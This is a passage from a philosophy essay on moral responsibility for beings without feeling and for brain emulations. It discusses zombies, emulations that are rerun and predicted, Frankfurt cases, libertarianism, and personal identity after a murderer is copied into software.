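A better objection comes from psychology. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, quotes the philosopher Neil Levy as saying that emotions might partly constitute reasoning. Anyone choosing among countless possible actions needs something to make a few stand out, and emotions do this. Levy nevertheless thinks that responsibility requires only information that is available throughout the mind. Madva grants that a zombie might have something that served the same function as emotions. But he cannot see this as genuine self-control if the zombie never feels the temptations it overcomes, and he thinks it deserves no more credit than ketchup does for getting itself out of the bottle. The comparison seems unfair because Ruth, unlike ketchup, can be stopped by reasons.

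Moral understanding takes more than responding to reasons, because someone could follow a moral rulebook without understanding it. Semler uses Alison Hills's account, on which a person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation, give one in her own words, and judge similar cases. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, thinks understanding takes more than these abilities. An unconscious care robot could follow the rules of good care without having any idea why they are good. People know from experience how much indifference and rudeness can hurt, and this knowledge also lets them revise the morality they grew up with. Véliz adds that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, but doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain.

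Semler responds that people understand many things they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one. People who have felt only ordinary sadness don't know what depression is like, and nobody knows how an octopus suffers, but people can still understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer. However, everyone in these examples can feel something, so the examples don't show that a being with no feelings could understand why cruelty is wrong. Semler concedes that this part of the argument is partly speculative, since no such being exists. Even so, Semler argues that anyone who insists feeling is necessary must explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad.

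Ruth is a stronger candidate for responsibility than Semler's robot, because she could feel until the surgery. She has had toothache and been let down by people, and what she learned still shapes her judgement, just as someone who goes blind at forty still knows what red means. An emulation started from a scan of Ruth's brain would be in an odder position, because it would remember pain without ever having felt any. Even so, it could explain why stealing is wrong, predict the client's distress and refrain from stealing because of it. It is hard to see what more the duty not to steal could require.

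### Blaming someone who cannot feel it

People often excuse one another for what they did without being aware of it, which may be why consciousness seems so important to blame. But someone who bumps into a stranger and says "I didn't see you there" is pleading ignorance, and how the collision felt to him doesn't affect the excuse. King and Carruthers (2022) make this point in *Responsibility and Consciousness* and set felt experience aside as "arguably irrelevant" to their subject. They define responsibility as deserving blame for bad things and praise for good ones, and argue that it doesn't always require even awareness.

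King and Carruthers describe attention as the outcome of a competition. While a person concentrates on one thing, a network in the brain compares other sights, sounds and memories with the person's goals and values, and directs attention to the important ones. This is how people notice their own name across a noisy party. One of their examples, taken from Levy, is a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to see friends that evening. The date on the calendar may have activated her memory of the anniversary, but the memory lost out to her dinner plans because it wasn't important enough to her. Her husband could reasonably complain that she doesn't care enough. He would have less to complain about if she had been preoccupied with a crisis at work, and more if she had been preoccupied with her fantasy football league. The blame depends on what she values, even though she never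 consciously dismissed the anniversary.

This suggests that a person can be blameworthy for something she did without any accompanying feeling. It doesn't settle whether Ruth can be blameworthy, because the forgetful wife will feel guilty when she finds out. Someone could accept everything King and Carruthers say and still hold that only beings with some capacity to feel can be blameworthy.

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma considers what an artificial agent would need to be accountable. The two traditional requirements are free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that both presuppose consciousness. Knowing right from wrong involves having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, spotting the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. Ruth can do all of this.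 But Himma also argues more directly that accountability requires consciousness, because praise, reward, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can experience states like pride and shame.

Madva develops this thought from Strawson's account of the reactive attitudes. Resentment, gratitude and guilt are partly feelings, and people who hold one another responsible care about what others feel towards them. Madva therefore thinks a zombie cannot be a full participant in this practice. He finds it absurd to praise or blame something wholeheartedly while knowing for certain that it can feel nothing in response, and he doubts that it could deserve the praise. It would be equally strange for a zombie to blame anyone else. It feels no rage when it shouts that it will never forgive someone, and it seems especially objectionable for a being to blame others if it can never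 be hurt by blame itself.

Two imaginary people are meant to illustrate this. Vera functions like everyone else, except that she feels a warm glow when blamed and a sting when praised. Madva thinks she is less responsible for her moral failures than an ordinary person would be, and that people should resent her less for them. Zed is normal except for brief spells in which everything "goes dark inside" while he behaves as usual. During one of them he tearfully tells an old friend how deeply sorry he is. The friend later learns that Zed felt nothing at the time. Madva expects the friend to feel cheated and perhaps to want the conversation again, and doubts that Zed apologised at all.

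Vera's case is less persuasive than it looks, because she is functionally identical to everyone else and so, by stipulation, does the right thing as readily as they do. People naturally sympathise with someone who has to do the right thing while it hurts, but that is because pain usually makes things harder. Madva admits that Vera is difficult to conceive of, since whether something feels good or bad is so closely tied to whether people pursue it. Zed's case is better, but it concerns an apology, which people value partly as a sign of what the other person feels. Suppose that during the dark spell Zed had instead told the friend's secret to a stranger for money. The friend might be puzzled to learn that Zed had felt nothing, but would probably not regard this as an excuse, because Zed knew what he was doing and why he shouldn't. Madva allows that responsibility for a particular act may not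 require any particular feeling, so he could accept this verdict about Zed and still exempt Ruth, who never feels anything.

Bernáth supports the same conclusion with an argument about what blame is for. He quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who asks how anyone would punish a machine. Bernáth regards blame as a mild form of punishment or as closely connected to a readiness to punish. If blame works by making people feel guilt or shame, there is no point in blaming something that can feel neither. He asks readers to imagine blaming a woman who agrees that she acted badly and promises to do better, but says she feels nothing about it. They would be baffled and would wonder whether it had been enough simply to tell her why her action was unacceptable.

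Unlike this woman, Ruth behaves as guilty people do. When the client confronts her, she blushes, avoids his eyes, loses sleep and starts paying the money back. Whatever state produces these reactions has the same effects as guilt, except that it doesn't hurt. If people blame wrongdoers to change how they behave, blaming Ruth will work as well as it ever did. It will fail only to the extent that they want her to feel bad.

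Madva could reply that there is nothing in Ruth to resent, because people resent ill will and a zombie feels none. But the forgetful wife doesn't feel her lack of concern for her anniversary either. It shows in what she does and doesn't pay attention to. Ruth's disregard for her client shows in the same way, since she gave the harm to him less weight than the money. The man in Strawson's example who treads on someone's hand out of contempt would hardly be excused if his contempt turned out to be a settled habit with no feeling attached.

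This makes it plausible that Ruth is blameworthy, but it won't convince everyone. Madva acknowledges that his own side relies on intuitions, but he thinks Levy's does too, because Levy argues that feeling makes no difference to what a zombie can do and so cannot matter, while a follower of Strawson will say that feeling obviously matters and so does make a difference. Semler accepts that people who put emotion at the centre of responsibility may not be persuaded.

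### What people say about unfeeling machines

Madva reports a 2015 study in which Joshua Shepherd asked people to imagine humanoid machines that acted just like human beings. Participants tended to agree that such machines could be conceived of without conscious sensations, but said that machines like this would lack free will and would not be morally responsible for behaving badly. They did hold phenomenally conscious machines responsible. Madva's explanation is that people see an unfeeling being as having no "skin in the game" of morality.

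King and Carruthers are more cautious, finding it unclear from Shepherd's results how people's judgements about feeling and responsibility are related. Even if most people think consciousness is necessary for responsibility, it might matter only because it usually accompanies something else that responsibility requires. A person who hears that a machine feels nothing could easily conclude that it doesn't care what happens to anyone, or doesn't really understand what it is doing. To rule this out, experimenters would have to describe a machine that feels nothing but demonstrably understands and looks after people's interests, and test whether participants still judge that it isn't responsible.

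Answers to such questions may also not predict very well how people would treat a zombie they met. Madva suspects people would find it extremely difficult to withhold their usual sympathy or resentment, and would sooner doubt the scientist who told them the zombie felt nothing. Ruth's colleagues, who have known her for years and have just discovered the theft, would probably be furious with her whatever the surgeons said.

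### The Extension Argument

Some philosophers have tried to show that unconscious machines could be responsible without going through the capacities one by one. Bernáth calls their reasoning the *Extension Argument* and finds complete versions of it in the work of Jaap Hage and, spread over several books and papers, Daniel Dennett. It concerns programs and robots that carry out fairly complex tasks without human intervention. He reconstructs it as follows:

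1. There is no metaphysical difference between highly developed unconscious machines and fully developed human beings that is relevant to moral responsibility.
2. If there is no such difference, whether people should hold either of them responsible depends on the overall value of the consequences of doing so.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good consequences overall.
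4. If holding a certain kind of being responsible has good consequences overall, then beings of that kind are responsible.

It follows that unconscious machines could turn out to be responsible. Hage defends premise 1 on the scientific ground that physical events have physical causes. This leaves nothing for felt intentions to do, so a lack of them can't make machines relevantly different from humans. He concludes that people attribute responsibility to one another rather than discovering it as they might a pond in a forest. Dennett's reason for attributing it is that people behave better when they know that others will hold them responsible. He also argues that nobody would have reason to care about responsibility if it served no social purpose, which is the idea behind premise 4.

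Bernáth thinks that the defence of premise 1 undermines the other premises. Most people find it obvious that feeling matters to blame and to moral understanding. According to the argument, they should give this up because science shows that feeling has no effects. But premises 2 and 4 are also ethical claims, and far more disputed ones. It seems unfair to hold anyone responsible merely because it is useful. To decide whether a man was responsible for a fire, people ask what he knew and did beforehand, not what good it would do to blame him. If science has shown that firm moral convictions are unreliable, the weaker convictions behind premises 2 and 4 can't be trusted either.

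A defender could answer that moral convictions are generally reliable and that science overturns only some of them. Bernáth considers this the most promising reply, but it would require a very strong scientific case, and he doubts that there is one. Hage relies on the lack of scientific evidence that felt experience causes anything, but from a purely scientific point of view there is also no evidence that felt experience exists. If people can nevertheless know from their own case that they feel pain, they can apparently know in the same way that pain makes them pull their hand back. A defender who denied that anyone feels anything would remove most of what makes consequences good or bad, and premises 2 and 4 depend on consequences. Bernáth also objects to premise 3 because nobody can predict the effects of so large a change in morality. Philosophers still disagree about whether holding even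 humans responsible does more good than harm.

These are serious problems for Hage and Dennett, but they don't affect the case for holding Ruth responsible. That case allows that feeling may have had many effects on her before the surgery, which the chips now produce in another way. Her responsibility can also rest on what she can recognise, understand and do, as in Semler's argument, rather than on the usefulness of blaming her. A functional copy of a normal adult keeps these capacities by definition, whereas a self-driving car has never had them.

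Bernáth suggests another option for those who want to hold unconscious machines responsible. They could follow Strawson and say that if a community spontaneously came to blame such machines, that would make the machines responsible, whatever they were like inside. He adds that this may not work, because people who blame something may have to regard it as conscious. If so, Ruth's colleagues could blame her only while they thought she was conscious and disbelieved the surgeons.

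### Deserving to suffer

Bernáth says that if the woman who feels no guilt had done something truly evil, people would stay angry and would still want her to feel worse. Wanting her to feel worse is different from wanting her to admit what she did and put it right. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve some suffering for what they have done, whether or not it improves them or deters anyone else.

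Ruth can pay the money back, lose her job and go to prison, and all of this would frustrate her desires without making her suffer. A murderer under anaesthetic can't suffer either, but he will be able to when he wakes up. Bernáth faces a similar problem about the dead, who can no longer feel anyone's blame, and answers that somebody could have blamed and punished them while they were alive. That answer doesn't work for a theft that Ruth commits after her last neuron has gone. It is more natural to say that this kind of desert doesn't apply to her than to insist that she deserves to suffer but can't. The case for requiring feeling is very strong here, because suffering is itself a feeling.

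How far this affects her blameworthiness depends on how closely blame is tied to punishment. Bernáth ties them closely, so if nobody can make Ruth suffer, he can conclude that she isn't responsible. But people can deserve blame without deserving pain. King and Carruthers define responsibility in terms of deserving blame or praise. They reject the philosopher Galen Strawson's definition, on which responsible people would have to deserve eternal punishment or reward, as far too demanding. Semler similarly says that a nonconscious agent could be praiseworthy even though some ways of praising it, such as those meant to make it happy, would be out of place. In the same way, Ruth's client might stop wanting to see her suffer but still hold the theft against her.

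If only beings that feel can be wronged, an unfeeling Ruth would be a moral agent but not a moral patient. On Semler's view, she could owe her client the money while he owed her nothing for her own sake. Holding her to her duties wouldn't wrong her if nobody can wrong her, though it may seem unfair to place duties on someone morality doesn't protect. Madva thinks Ruth would be neither responsible nor owed much consideration, and suggests that beheading a zombie might be about as wrong in itself as chopping down a tree.

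## An emulation that can be rerun and predicted

Ruth still made each choice only once when she had chips in her skull. An emulation of her brain would be a program, so its operators could save it, restart it from the saved state and make it choose again. They could also run it in advance to predict what it would do. This gives opponents of step 1 a new argument, because a theft that somebody can replay and predict may no longer seem to be up to the thief.

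### One choice, three thousand runs

In an invented example, engineers scan Ruth's brain, and the emulation takes over her job as a bookkeeper. At 10.07 one morning, the emulated Ruth moves a client's money into her own account. To investigate, the operators run a saved copy of her state from 10.00 three thousand times. They do the runs one after another, which avoids the question of who is guilty when several copies run at once.

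In the first thousand runs, everything is the same as on the day of the theft, including every email and the moment it arrives. She steals every time. This shows that the program is deterministic and that the operators saved everything the choice depended on, but not that she was unable to respond to reasons, because nobody gave her any new ones.

Real neurons are noisy, so in the next thousand runs the operators let the simulated neurons vary slightly at random. She steals in about 600 of them. The decision was evidently close, and tiny disturbances could tip it. Her client may think a little better of her because she came close to not stealing, but that hardly excuses the theft.

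For the last thousand runs, the operators leave the noise on and add an email at 10.01 announcing that an auditor will check the account at noon. She never steals in these runs, so the true rate of theft is probably below 0.3 per cent. These runs are the most informative about her responsibility, because they show that the process that produced the theft doesn't lead to one when she has a strong enough reason not to steal. This is the reactivity that Fischer and Ravizza require. The runs don't yet show that she recognises moral reasons, because fear of an auditor isn't one. To test for that, the operators could tell her instead that the client needs the money for an operation, see whether she steals less often, and ask her why.

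No court can test a human defendant this way, so rerunning the emulation would give the operators better evidence of her responsibility than anyone has of an ordinary thief's.

### Aaronson's freebits

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sees little reason to credit a system with free will if an outsider could predict it completely in practice. He accepts that a person might have free will in a universe that runs on impersonal laws, but he is troubled by the idea of an actual machine that predicts all of someone's choices and lets her check the predictions afterwards. A perfect predictor of a person would respond to every situation as she does, so no test could distinguish it from a second copy of her.

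Accurate probabilities would trouble him just as much. If the best possible forecast gives a 60 per cent probability that Ruth will steal, and is as reliable as physicists' forecasts of radioactive decay, he thinks she is no freer than if the probability were 100 per cent. A radioactive atom decays at a random moment, but nobody thinks this gives it free will. He is interested instead in *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, which people have no agreed way to express in probabilities. For example, people have no agreed odds that humans will contact an alien civilisation within 500 years, whereas almost everyone would give the same odds that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now.

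Aaronson looks for a physical source of such uncertainty, starting with the *no-cloning theorem* of quantum mechanics. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and can be, for example, the polarisation of a photon (a particle of light). The qubit's state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the numbers α and β determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1. The measurement gives only one result and destroys the remaining information about α and β.

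Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they turn a combination of states into the same combination of the results. The machine would therefore have to turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two real copies of the qubit would be in the state

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These can match only if α or β is zero, so no machine can copy every qubit. The theorem applies only to unknown states, because anyone who knows how to prepare a particular state can prepare it again.

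In Aaronson's proposal, a *freebit* is a qubit that remains subject to Knightian uncertainty even in the fullest description physics allows. The uncertainty has to go back to the initial state of the universe. A photon whose polarisation depends on a laser in the next room would not carry a freebit, because a predictor could measure the laser without disturbing it. A better candidate is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe that still reaches the earth.

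A freebit could affect a decision through a chain of small events. An electron in the brain absorbs a photon, and this shifts a few molecules near a channel in a neuron's membrane. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and other neurons fire in turn. If this happened in Ruth's brain before she stole, nobody could have worked out even the probability of the theft.

One might object that Ruth's choice is hardly her own if it depends on the early universe. Aaronson borrows a reply from the philosopher Carl Hoefer. The basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time, so one could treat Ruth's choice as determining the photon's earlier state, rather than the reverse. Aaronson allows this only for microscopic facts that nobody could have learned without disturbing them, so her choice could not change whether a dinosaur once kicked a stone.

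If this picture is right, nobody could make a perfect backup of a brain, but anyone with access to an ordinary computer running an emulation could read and copy the bits that store it. Aaronson objects to the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, so he regards deleting one of several copies of an emulation as at worst like damage to property, but would have people prosecute the deletion of the last copy as murder. This view concerns how others may treat an emulation. He doesn't conclude that emulations are blameless, and he expects the free-will debate to have little effect on the law for the foreseeable future, because any conclusion would apply equally to the accused and the accusers. His picture implies that the emulated Ruth is innocent only if free will requires Knightian unpredictability, as he also believes, and blame requires free will in this sense.

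Aaronson says he remains sceptical of the picture himself and claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. In the objection he takes most seriously, a deterministic program converses as well as a person and breaks ties between options by using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If those movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, the program seems to gain freedom when the gerbil is connected and lose it when the gerbil is disconnected. That is absurd, and it isn't obvious why a source of uncertainty inside the skull should be any different.

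He answers that the gerbil is a separate part, whereas it may be impossible to replace the brain's source of uncertainty without disrupting its thinking. That depends on how brains work. If a scan could capture everything relevant to Ruth's thinking without touching any quantum details, her freebits would be as replaceable as the gerbil.

For this picture to hold, physicists would also have to find quantum states that reach brains from the beginning of the universe without passing through anything a predictor could have measured. The cosmic background radiation isn't enough by itself, because it dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and someone deep in a mine would be shielded from it but presumably no less free. Neuroscientists would have to show that a brain can amplify one microscopic event into a different decision, and find out how long this takes. The event must also have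 almost no large-scale effects except through the brain, or a predictor could learn about it from its other effects. When the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked neuroscientists whether the randomness in neurons comes from quantum physics, they told him that nobody knew or that it was a question for another field.

Even if all this evidence turned up, it would show only that brains are unpredictable in a way that emulations aren't. The photon would give Ruth no reason to steal or to refrain, so it is hard to see how it could make her more to blame.

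### Why prediction is no excuse

Compatibilists think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Suppose the operators run the emulated Ruth overnight, write down that she will take the money, and seal the note in an envelope for her to open after the theft. Aaronson, who discusses such envelopes, thinks reliable predictions would radically change how a person saw herself. He may be right, but the note did not influence what Ruth did, and she took the money because she wanted it.

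People are already predictable to some extent. Aaronson wrote a crude program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right about 70 per cent of the time. He thinks a machine with near-perfect accuracy would be far more threatening. A compatibilist can answer that a very honest bookkeeper is almost perfectly predictable when she has a chance to steal, and her colleagues praise her for it. It would be odd for predictability to excuse theft without also reducing the credit people get for honesty.

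Some predictable people do have an excuse. Someone with an irresistible compulsion to steal might keep stealing even after getting the email about the auditor. His excuse is that reasons can't stop him, and his predictability is at most evidence of that. The emulated Ruth doesn't have this excuse, because she stops whenever she hears about the auditor.

She might still object that in the thousand identical runs she could not have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) argues in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this need not excuse anyone. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do something and is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him do it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones had no alternative, yet he seems just as responsible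 as he would have been if Black had not been there.

Frankfurt notes that a machine could take Black's place. On the emulation's computer, this could be a program that watches for signs that Ruth is about to leave the money alone and, if it saw any, would rewrite her state so that she took it. If she takes the money without any intervention, the program's presence does little to excuse her.

One reply is that Ruth did have an alternative, because she could have shown the sign that would have triggered the program. Uzquiano calls this the "flicker of freedom" response in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*. This alternative seems too small to matter, because the sign might be an involuntary flicker of activity that comes before any decision to be honest.

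A more serious difficulty is that the monitoring program plays no part in the theft, while in a deterministic emulation the causes that make the theft inevitable also produce it. *Responsibility and Control (1982)* accepts that Frankfurt has separated responsibility from control, but denies that this shows responsibility to be consistent with determinism. Frankfurt anticipated part of the problem. Under his principle, a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise, so someone who really wanted to do what he did may be responsible even if it was inevitable. The emulated Ruth may therefore be responsible, though anyone who thinks that determinism itself excuses people will reject the principle.

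*Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* defends compatibilism but calls Frankfurt's strategy a bad one, and argues that his stories should not persuade anyone who thinks responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. A compatibilist of this kind could say that Ruth had that ability all along and used it in the runs with the auditor.

### Would true randomness help?

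Libertarians about free will agree that responsibility is incompatible with determinism, but think that people are responsible because some of their choices are undetermined. Kane (2009) argues in *Libertarianism* that free will requires *ultimate responsibility*, the power to be the ultimate originator of at least some of one's aims. People exercise this power in *self-forming actions*, which shape their characters. The website Information Philosopher describes his example of a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She has strong moral reasons to help the victim, but her ambition gives her strong reasons to hurry on. Kane thinks that the outcome of her struggle is undetermined and that, whichever way she decides, she helps shape the person she becomes.

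The emulated Ruth was torn in much the same way at 10.00. Whether her choice was undetermined depends on where the noise came from. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by a fixed rule from a starting number, which would leave everything determined. But the operators could install a device that takes its numbers from radioactive decay. If it fed them into the simulated neurons while she was deliberating, at the points where a living brain has noise of its own, her computer would seem to lack nothing that Kane could find in a living brain. A device that picked an option at random after she had finished deliberating would be less suitable, because the outcome would no longer come from her effort to decide.

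It follows, strangely, that she could be ultimately responsible only with the device, even though she would deliberate in the same way and steal in about 600 runs out of 1,000 with either kind of numbers. Aaronson considers a similar swap in a robot and thinks it obvious that the robot's free will can't depend on it. If the operators recorded the device's numbers and fed them in again, the theft would repeat exactly, but this time it would be determined. Kane's account seems to make her ultimately responsible for the original choice but not for the repeat.

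Kane also allows people to be responsible for determined acts that result from a character they formed earlier. So the emulated Ruth might be responsible even in the thousand identical runs if the woman whose brain the engineers scanned had formed that character through her own choices, and if the emulation inherits the credit and blame for them. *Self-Forming Actions, Non-Self-Forming Actions, and Indeterminism* argues that Kane's naturalistic assumptions make all human choices undetermined, which would undercut his distinction between acts that form a character and determined acts that result from it. In an emulation, operators could at least keep the two kinds separate by switching the device on and off.

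More broadly, chance doesn't seem to give anyone more control. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines God returning the universe a thousand times to the moment before Alice either lies or tells the truth. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes the passage, in which she tells the truth in about half the replays. Van Inwagen thinks anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was a matter of chance. The noisy runs are a small version of this experiment. Until the noise differs, the Ruth who steals and the Ruth who doesn't are identical, so the difference between them looks like luck.

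Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, points out that the proportion of replays ending in a given choice need not settle at a number between 0 and 1. The choices could all be the same, or the proportion might never settle. A proportion that never settles is the pattern closest to Aaronson's Knightian uncertainty, and an emulation with a fixed source of noise won't produce one. On Aaronson's view, though, nobody could carry out the experiment on a brain, because nobody could restore its exact state.

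Some libertarians hold that the agent, and not merely events within the agent, must cause the decision. A source of random numbers wouldn't meet this requirement, but it is no easier to see how a living neuron would, so the requirement gives a biological brain no clear advantage over an emulation.

### Nobody chose their own starting point

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody can be ultimately responsible for anything, whether or not determinism is true. (He is the son of P. F. Strawson, whose account of resentment points in a very different direction.) His *Basic Argument* goes roughly as follows:

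1. When people act for reasons, what they do depends on how they are mentally, including their values and preferences.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for how they are, at least in some crucial mental respects.
3. For that, they must have deliberately chosen to be that way.
4. They could make such a choice only in the light of values they already had, and they would have to be responsible for those values too.
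5. This would require an earlier choice, based on still earlier values, and so on without end.

People can change themselves, but how they try and how far they succeed depend on what heredity and experience have already made them. Random events don't make them any more responsible, because nobody is responsible for those either. Galen Strawson raises this objection to Kane, asking why someone whose undetermined efforts happen to improve her character isn't merely lucky.

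The emulation didn't choose the scan it started from, just as Ruth didn't choose her genes or her childhood. It might have more power over its character than any human, because with access to its own program it could find the connections behind its greed and weaken them. But it would make these edits because of values the scan had given it, so the same regress would arise.

Compatibilists reject step 2's demand for self-creation as a condition of responsibility. Galen Strawson has in mind the kind of responsibility that could make eternal punishment just, but a client who wants a refund and an honest apology is asking for much less. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson’s Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, adds that some ordinary ideas about responsibility support the demand for self-creation and others contradict it.

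If the Basic Argument succeeds, the emulated Ruth isn't ultimately responsible for the theft, but the original Ruth wouldn't have been either, so anyone who uses the argument to excuse the emulation has to excuse the original too.

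## A murderer who is copied into software

The emulated Ruth stole after her brain had become a program, so there was never any doubt about who the thief was. If someone commits a crime with an ordinary brain and engineers copy that brain afterwards, it is much less clear who is guilty. Suppose that Owen, a normal adult, goes through the following in a single year:

- In March, he pays a company to scan his brain as a backup. He has no thought of killing anyone.
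- In July, he poisons his business partner for the insurance money.
- In August, with the police closing in, he has a second scan, which destroys his brain.
- In September, the company starts running two copies of the August scan, one in Leeds and one in Bristol.
- In October, a technician secretly edits the Bristol copy, making it greedier and less concerned about other people. A week later, it steals a customer's savings.

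Even if emulations can be responsible for what they do, we can't decide who is guilty of the murder until we know what connects a wrongdoer to the person others later blame. New acts, such as the theft, raise a different problem, because some philosophers think responsible agents must have acquired their values in the right way.

### The backup from March

Until August, only Owen can be responsible for anything. The March file records his memories and values, but nothing deliberates or acts until someone runs it.

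Suppose after Owen's death his mother has the company run the March scan. The copy wakes up believing it is still March and is horrified to hear about the poisoning. Schwitzgebel discusses a very similar case in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*. Shriya, a conscious AI person, dies in a parachuting accident in August, and a new Shriya wakes up from a backup made in March. Schwitzgebel asks whether she should go to prison for crimes the earlier Shriya committed in July, and suggests a defence. If engineers had installed the backup in a second body in March, the second Shriya would have lived her own life and would not have been responsible for what the first one did in July. The actual case differs only in that the engineers installed the backup later.

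It is hard to see how a delay could make anyone guilty, so the March copy of Owen seems innocent. It differs from a man who kills someone and then forgets, because he decided to kill and the copy's past includes no such decision. John Locke, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* quotes, asked how punishing someone for acts he doesn't remember would differ from his "being created miserable". That objection applies to punishing the March copy, but it also applies to punishing the forgetful killer, who seems to deserve less protection.

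The verdict would change if Owen had already been planning the murder in March. Pummer (2014), in *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, imagines a man who knows he is about to divide into two people and intends one to rob a bank and the other to write a cheque to a malaria charity. Pummer thinks that if the donor deserves any punishment, it might be because he is a continuation of someone who intended to rob, and that it makes no difference whether the robbery takes place. Likewise, a copy made of Owen while he was planning the murder could be to blame for the plan, though not for the poisoning.

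A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post objects that people could exploit a rule letting restored persons off. Anyone who didn't mind going back to an old backup could commit a crime, enjoy the benefits and start again with a clean record. The commenter concludes that the new Shriya needs to be punished. This is a real problem for lawmakers, but it shows only that punishing her would be useful. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation in other ways, for instance by preventing any copy of Owen from receiving the insurance money.

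A restored person may still have obligations that arose after the backup. Schwitzgebel thinks that if the earlier Shriya promised in July to give lectures in China, the new one should perhaps give them, though maybe not if the backup was five years old. Owing something because of what a predecessor did is different from being guilty of it. Jeff Sebo's *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) uses such differences to argue that even if nobody remains the same agent over time, people can still be complicit in past acts, open to criticism for them, or liable for them, much as they can be for what others have done.

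### From Owen to two copies

The copies in Leeds and Bristol remember the poisoning and the decision to do it. But if a person lasts only as long as his body, Owen died in August, and the copies are new people with a murderer's memories. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, points out that this would make murder easier to get away with. A killer who expected to survive copying could shoot his enemy and then step into a machine that destroyed his body and built a replica. The authorities would have to call it a murder-suicide and let the replica go. Walker offers this as a way to choose between theories if the other arguments are evenly balanced. It has the same weakness as the comment about Shriya, because a convenient rule for punishment need not be a true account of guilt.

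Walker also has an argument that doesn't depend on consequences. If scientists discovered that an alien machine vaporises everyone's body each night and replaces it with an exact duplicate, Walker thinks most people would still believe they had existed for years, and nobody would refuse to look after their children by claiming to have been born that morning. Presumably they wouldn't release every prisoner either. Walker admits this may not refute the bodily view, but it suggests that guilt can outlast a body.

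The main alternative is that people survive through psychological continuity. Derek Parfit developed the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man has direct psychological connections to his earlier self if, for example, he remembers what he did, carries out an intention he formed then, or still has the same beliefs and character. Many of these connections disappear over decades, but if each day is strongly connected to the next, a chain of overlapping connections can link an old man to a child he no longer remembers being. Parfit calls this continuity, and he doesn't think it matters whether a brain or a machine maintains it. On this view, if the company had run only the Leeds copy, that copy would have been Owen.

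The Bristol copy is continuous with Owen in the same way. The copies can't both be Owen, because then they would be the same person, yet the police can question one while the other is switched off. There is also no reason to choose one over the other. Parfit concludes that in cases like this the original person is neither of them, since a later person is identical to an earlier one only if nobody else is equally continuous with the earlier one. Philosophers call this a *no-branching condition*. It has an absurd result if we add the common assumption that people can deserve punishment only for what they themselves did. If the company ran one copy, Owen would still exist and could deserve punishment, but if it ran two, nobody could.

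In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), Walker argues that problems of this kind give us good moral reasons to think any account of identity that doesn't allow a person to branch is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. Pummer gives up the other assumption instead. In his main example, an accident separates the two halves of a killer's brain, and surgeons transplant each half into a new body. Either of the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would have been the killer if the other had not survived. Lefty might ask how he can deserve punishment for what someone else did. Pummer thinks the answer is easy. He says that Lefty is the killer's *continuer*, and that only a technicality in the logic of identity prevents him from being the killer, which shouldn't get him off a murder charge.

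Walker's problem therefore doesn't force anyone to accept branching. One can also say, with Parfit, that the copies are not Owen but can be guilty of what he did.

### Two murderers in one body

David Lewis avoids the choice by saying there were two people all along. On his view, a person is a series of short-lived stages linked by psychological continuity, and two people can share some of their stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The person now in Leeds and the person now in Bristol both existed in July and shared the body that did the poisoning, so both are murderers.

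Philosophers now call this view *multiple occupancy*. In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), Lewis says that a shared stage does the thinking for everyone it belongs to, so they share all its thoughts. He is writing about the wish to survive, but the same holds for the intention to kill, so neither copy can claim that only the other intended the murder. Lewis also discusses an insurance scheme that records people's minds and plays the latest recording into a new body after a fatal accident. He places the split at the moment of recording. On that account, if someone ran Owen's March scan, the resulting person would have split from the others in March and taken no part in the murder, which agrees with Shriya's defence.

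On Lewis's view, the number of murderers in July depends on how many copies the company runs in September, which is strange. If it ran a thousand, a thousand people sharing one body would have poisoned Owen's partner. Uzquiano's course notes, *Survival and Identity*, explain how a follower of Lewis can make this less strange. Two people are *identical at a time* if they both exist then and have the same stage. Counting people this way gives one murderer in July and two in September. This matches ordinary speech, but the view still implies that two people were there in July.

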